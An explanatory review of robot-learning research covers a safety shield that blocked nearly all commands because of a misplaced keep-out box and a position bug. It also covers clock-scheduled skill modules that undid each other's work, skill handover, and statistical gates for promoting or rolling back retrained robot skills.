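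Near the outer edge of the workspace, the shield removed only the part of a command that pointed outwards. In the keep-out box, it replaced the whole command with zeros, for both arms in the two-arm task, so an arm that entered would get no command to leave. A fallback in the Simplex architecture, by contrast, has to bring the robot back to where the main controller can resume.

A bug in the evaluation program made this worse. The program looked up the gripper's position in a place where the simulation software never stored it, found nothing, and used the default position, (0, 0, 0). The gripper never went there, but that point is in the middle of the keep-out box, so the shield blocked every command wherever the arm actually was.

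The researchers had earlier presented the shield as a success, reporting that it blocked every unsafe action and added 2.3 milliseconds per decision. Their test recorded violations, blocked commands and delay, but not whether the robot completed its task, so a shield that blocked everything would get the best possible score.

### The shield with the correct position

Qin and colleagues then gave the shield the gripper's real position and ran 50 episodes per task with the shield and 50 without it. They inserted commands to move too fast, leave the workspace or push down too hard.

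| Task | Violations without shield | Violations with shield | Reduction | Commands replaced with zeros | Task success without and with shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up an object | 7,806 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Place an object | 9,165 | 70 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 0% and 0% |
| Stack two objects | 10,072 | 0 | 100% | 99.8% | 0% and 0% |
| Fit a nut on a peg | 8,469 | 152 | 98.2% | 98.0% | 0% and 0% |
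| Put three objects in bins | 8,847 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% and 0% |
| Fit a peg in a hole, two arms | 6,099 | 3,973 | 34.9% | 75.1% | 2% and 0% |

The badly placed box was therefore enough to stop the robot even without the wiring error.

The success rates are weak evidence of this, because on five tasks the robot never succeeded without the shield either. Four of those tasks used untrained modules, and the fifth used the trained stacking module. On the peg task, success fell from one episode in 50 to none, but this could easily be luck, since a policy that succeeds 2% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 50 times in a row. The share of commands replaced with zeros is much better evidence, because a robot that loses between three-quarters and all of its commands cannot do useful work, however good its skills are.

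The shield missed most violations on the peg task because it checked only the first arm's position. Its force limit was also misleading, because the code calculated "force" from the size of the movement command without measuring contact. The limit therefore acted as a second speed limit.

Qin and colleagues expect that moving the box and supplying the right position would take an afternoon. They make no safety claim for the repaired shield because nobody has shown that the robot can complete its tasks with it. The SafeHarness tests avoided this problem by counting safe successes, and the unrepaired shield would have scored zero on that measure.

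### Four policies taking turns

The researchers read the code and found that each of the system's four modules had learned the whole task, although the documentation described them as covering successive phases. A clock gave the modules control in turn, dividing each 500-step episode into eight turns of about 62 steps, two for each module. The fixed planner did not influence this schedule.

In an early comparison on the peg task, the four modules reached an average best success rate of 55.6%, against 13.3% for a single policy. But the four modules together had 200,000 training steps per iteration, while the single policy had 20,000. Qin and colleagues then trained one policy with the full 200,000 steps and compared the first eight iterations of four runs of each approach.

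| Measure | One policy | Four policies on a clock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best success rate, average over runs | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Episodes in which the peg was fully in the hole at some point | 68.8% | 28.0% |
| Share of those episodes in which it was still there at the end, average over runs | 0.734 | 0.023 |

The last row shows the main fault. The simulator counts a success only if the peg is in the hole at the final step. But after one module inserted the peg, the clock soon switched control to another, which had learned its own way of doing the task and usually moved the peg out again.

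On this measure, every run with one policy did better than every run with the clock. With four runs of each kind, chance alone would separate them this completely, in either direction, in 2 of 70 cases (p = 0.029).

To test the explanation, the researchers changed only the rule for passing control, without retraining the modules. Whichever module had control when the peg went in now kept it until the end of the episode. This restored a termination condition, a rule that lets a skill run until its own work is done. Under the clock rule, the peg went in during 58 episodes and was still in the hole at the end of 4. Under the new rule, it went in during 56 and was still there at the end of 32. Overall success rose from 3.3% to 26.7%, and all four runs improved.

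The experiment is good evidence that the clock caused most of the losses. Under the new rule, the robot still lost the peg in 24 episodes, so the modules were also not very good at holding it in place. The rule also relied on the simulator to report that the peg was in, whereas a physical robot would have to sense this itself.

These results are evidence against giving control to whole-task policies on a timed schedule. The system never divided a task into phases, so the results aren't evidence against that approach.

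### Handover between skills

In the options framework, a common theory of learned skills, each skill has a set of states in which it can start and a condition for when it ends. A planner can run two skills in sequence if the first ends in a state where the second can start. Contracts in a sequence must fit together in the same way. The clock did not depend on either the start states or the end condition.

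The condition is harder to meet when the order to switch comes from outside and can come at any moment. *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (Gigliotti, Maiorana and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. One of its examples is a wheeled robot with one skill for driving fast in a straight line and another for tight turns at low speed. Each skill is safe at the speed it was learned at, but the robot rolls over if the turning skill takes over at full speed.

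The usual remedy is to stop the robot before each switch, which works but wastes time and momentum, for example when a humanoid is running and needs to jump. Gigliotti and colleagues instead train a "bridge", a short connecting policy that brings the robot into a state from which the next skill can succeed. For the wheeled robot, the bridge slows it down just enough for the turn. The skills stay unchanged, so engineers can still test each one separately. The researchers have so far published only videos and descriptions, without counts of successful handovers.

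Retraining a skill can break a handover that used to work. Suppose a new version of the driving skill gets the robot to its destination sooner but at a higher speed. A gate that tested only the driving skill would promote it, and the unchanged turning skill could then tip the robot over. The gate should therefore also test an updated skill together with the skills that run before and after it.

### Tests that would have found these faults

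Qin and colleagues propose the first three tests in the table. The others follow from the remaining failures.

| Test | Fault it would have exposed |
| --- | --- |
| Pass the commands from a successful run through the shield and count how many it blocks | The keep-out box lay across the workspace |
| Compare the position the shield receives with the position the robot reports | The shield checked (0, 0, 0) |
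| Measure both violations and completed tasks, with and without the shield | The shield prevented violations by stopping the robot |
| Send unsafe commands to each arm separately | The shield did not check the second arm |
| Damage skills by amounts just above and below the limits for promotion and rollback | The injected damage made the gate's test too easy, and rollback missed smaller losses |
| Check that a finished task is still finished after control passes to another skill | The next module pulled the peg out |
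| Record which parts of the software actually run | Two of the three learning methods never ran |

The successful run should come before any test with unsafe commands, because a shield that blocks all movement will pass every one of those tests. The third test needs a policy that normally succeeds, because the success rate of a policy that nearly always fails can barely drop when the shield is added. If the policy succeeds in 45 of 50 episodes without the shield and in none with it, the problem is obvious.

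The second test should also treat a missing position as an error. The evaluation program substituted a plausible number, so nothing in its output looked wrong.

The last test covers a fault outside the shield. According to the earlier account, the system learned from demonstrations, from code written by a language model, and by trial and error, but only trial and error ever ran. The shield was also inactive throughout training. Neither problem had shown up in any measurement, and the researchers found both by reading the code.

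### Other evidence on updating learned skills

All the results for the gate, rollback and the clock come from one simulated task, with one learning algorithm and four runs per method. Random noise is also an artificial kind of damage. Real retraining might produce a skill that works faster and earns more reward but hits the table harder, and a gate that checks only reward would promote it.

Yu (2026), in *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, tested a stricter kind of gate, also in simulation. Qin and colleagues' gate accepts a new version unless it is clearly worse, whereas Yu's accepts it at once only if it is clearly better. If two versions succeed in k₁ of n₁ and k₂ of n₂ trials, the gate first calculates

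w = 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/(n₁ + 2) + p₂(1 − p₂)/(n₂ + 2)], where p = (k + 1)/(n + 2) for each version.

This is roughly the margin of error for the difference between their success rates. The gate promotes the new version if its success rate is higher by at least 1.5w, and sends it for a second test if the gain is smaller.

An earlier experiment supports Yu's strictness. A new version succeeded in 63 of 100 episodes, compared with 55% for its predecessor, and Yu's software promoted it. Over 1,200 episodes, it succeeded only 56.5% of the time. By the formula, w is about 13 percentage points here, so immediate promotion would have required a gain of about 20 points, not the 8 observed. Yu also let an operator set the margin directly, and used 12 points in the main tests.

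Checking the results repeatedly also produces false promotions. Yu simulated an operator who checked the results after every 100 episodes and stopped as soon as a standard statistical test favoured the new version. When the two versions were equally good, the operator promoted the new one 16% of the time, about three times the 5% the test is supposed to allow. Tests designed for repeated checking kept the rate below 1%.

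But fewer false promotions did not lead to better skills. In the one training run that Yu examined closely, taking the last version gave 60.0% success on tasks not used for selection, while the gate with the 12-point margin averaged 50.0%. That run kept improving until the end, which favours the last version. Yu expects the opposite result when a skill gets worse late in training, but did not test this.

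Yu's software also marks a skill's measured success rate as out of date whenever the skill's parameters change. The rule makes sense for a robot whose planner chooses skills by their past success rates, but it had not yet been used in a real training run.

Tests on physical robots take far more time. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) trains skills on data from a fleet of up to 96 robots and tests them on two robots that contributed no training data. Robots of the same model can differ in calibration and hardware, so this checks whether an update also works on a robot it has never controlled. The tasks include folding clothes and plugging in a phone charger. Each policy gets 120 trials per task, 60 on each robot. Even so, if two policies each succeed about half the time, a difference of less than about 13 percentage points between them could be due to chance.

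In Qin and colleagues' system, each module has its own parameters, so retraining one leaves the others unchanged. When a single network performs many tasks, retraining it for one can make it worse at another. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) therefore recommends tracking versions and testing each update on old and new tasks, and against the safety constraints, before the robot uses it.

*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes robots that switch to another approach when a learned skill fails. Such a robot may complete the task even though the new version of a skill did not work, so a gate that counts completed tasks could promote a bad version. The paper's method scores the skill itself and can restore the old version early if the new one clearly fails.

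Restoring the old parameters may not be enough, because the robot also keeps written advice from past attempts. While a bad version is on trial, the robot may record that it should avoid the skill. If this advice stayed after a rollback, the robot would keep avoiding the old version, which worked. The software therefore changes the advice to name the version now in use and marks any warning against the skill as unverified. It does the same after a successful update, because old warnings could keep the robot from discovering that the new version works.

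*RoboLineage* (2026) describes software that compares a new policy with the one it came from and writes a ticket that recommends using the new policy, waiting, rolling back or collecting more data. The ticket lists the evidence, the remaining risks and the version to restore if something goes wrong. The software does not switch policies itself; people do that through the laboratory's approved procedure.
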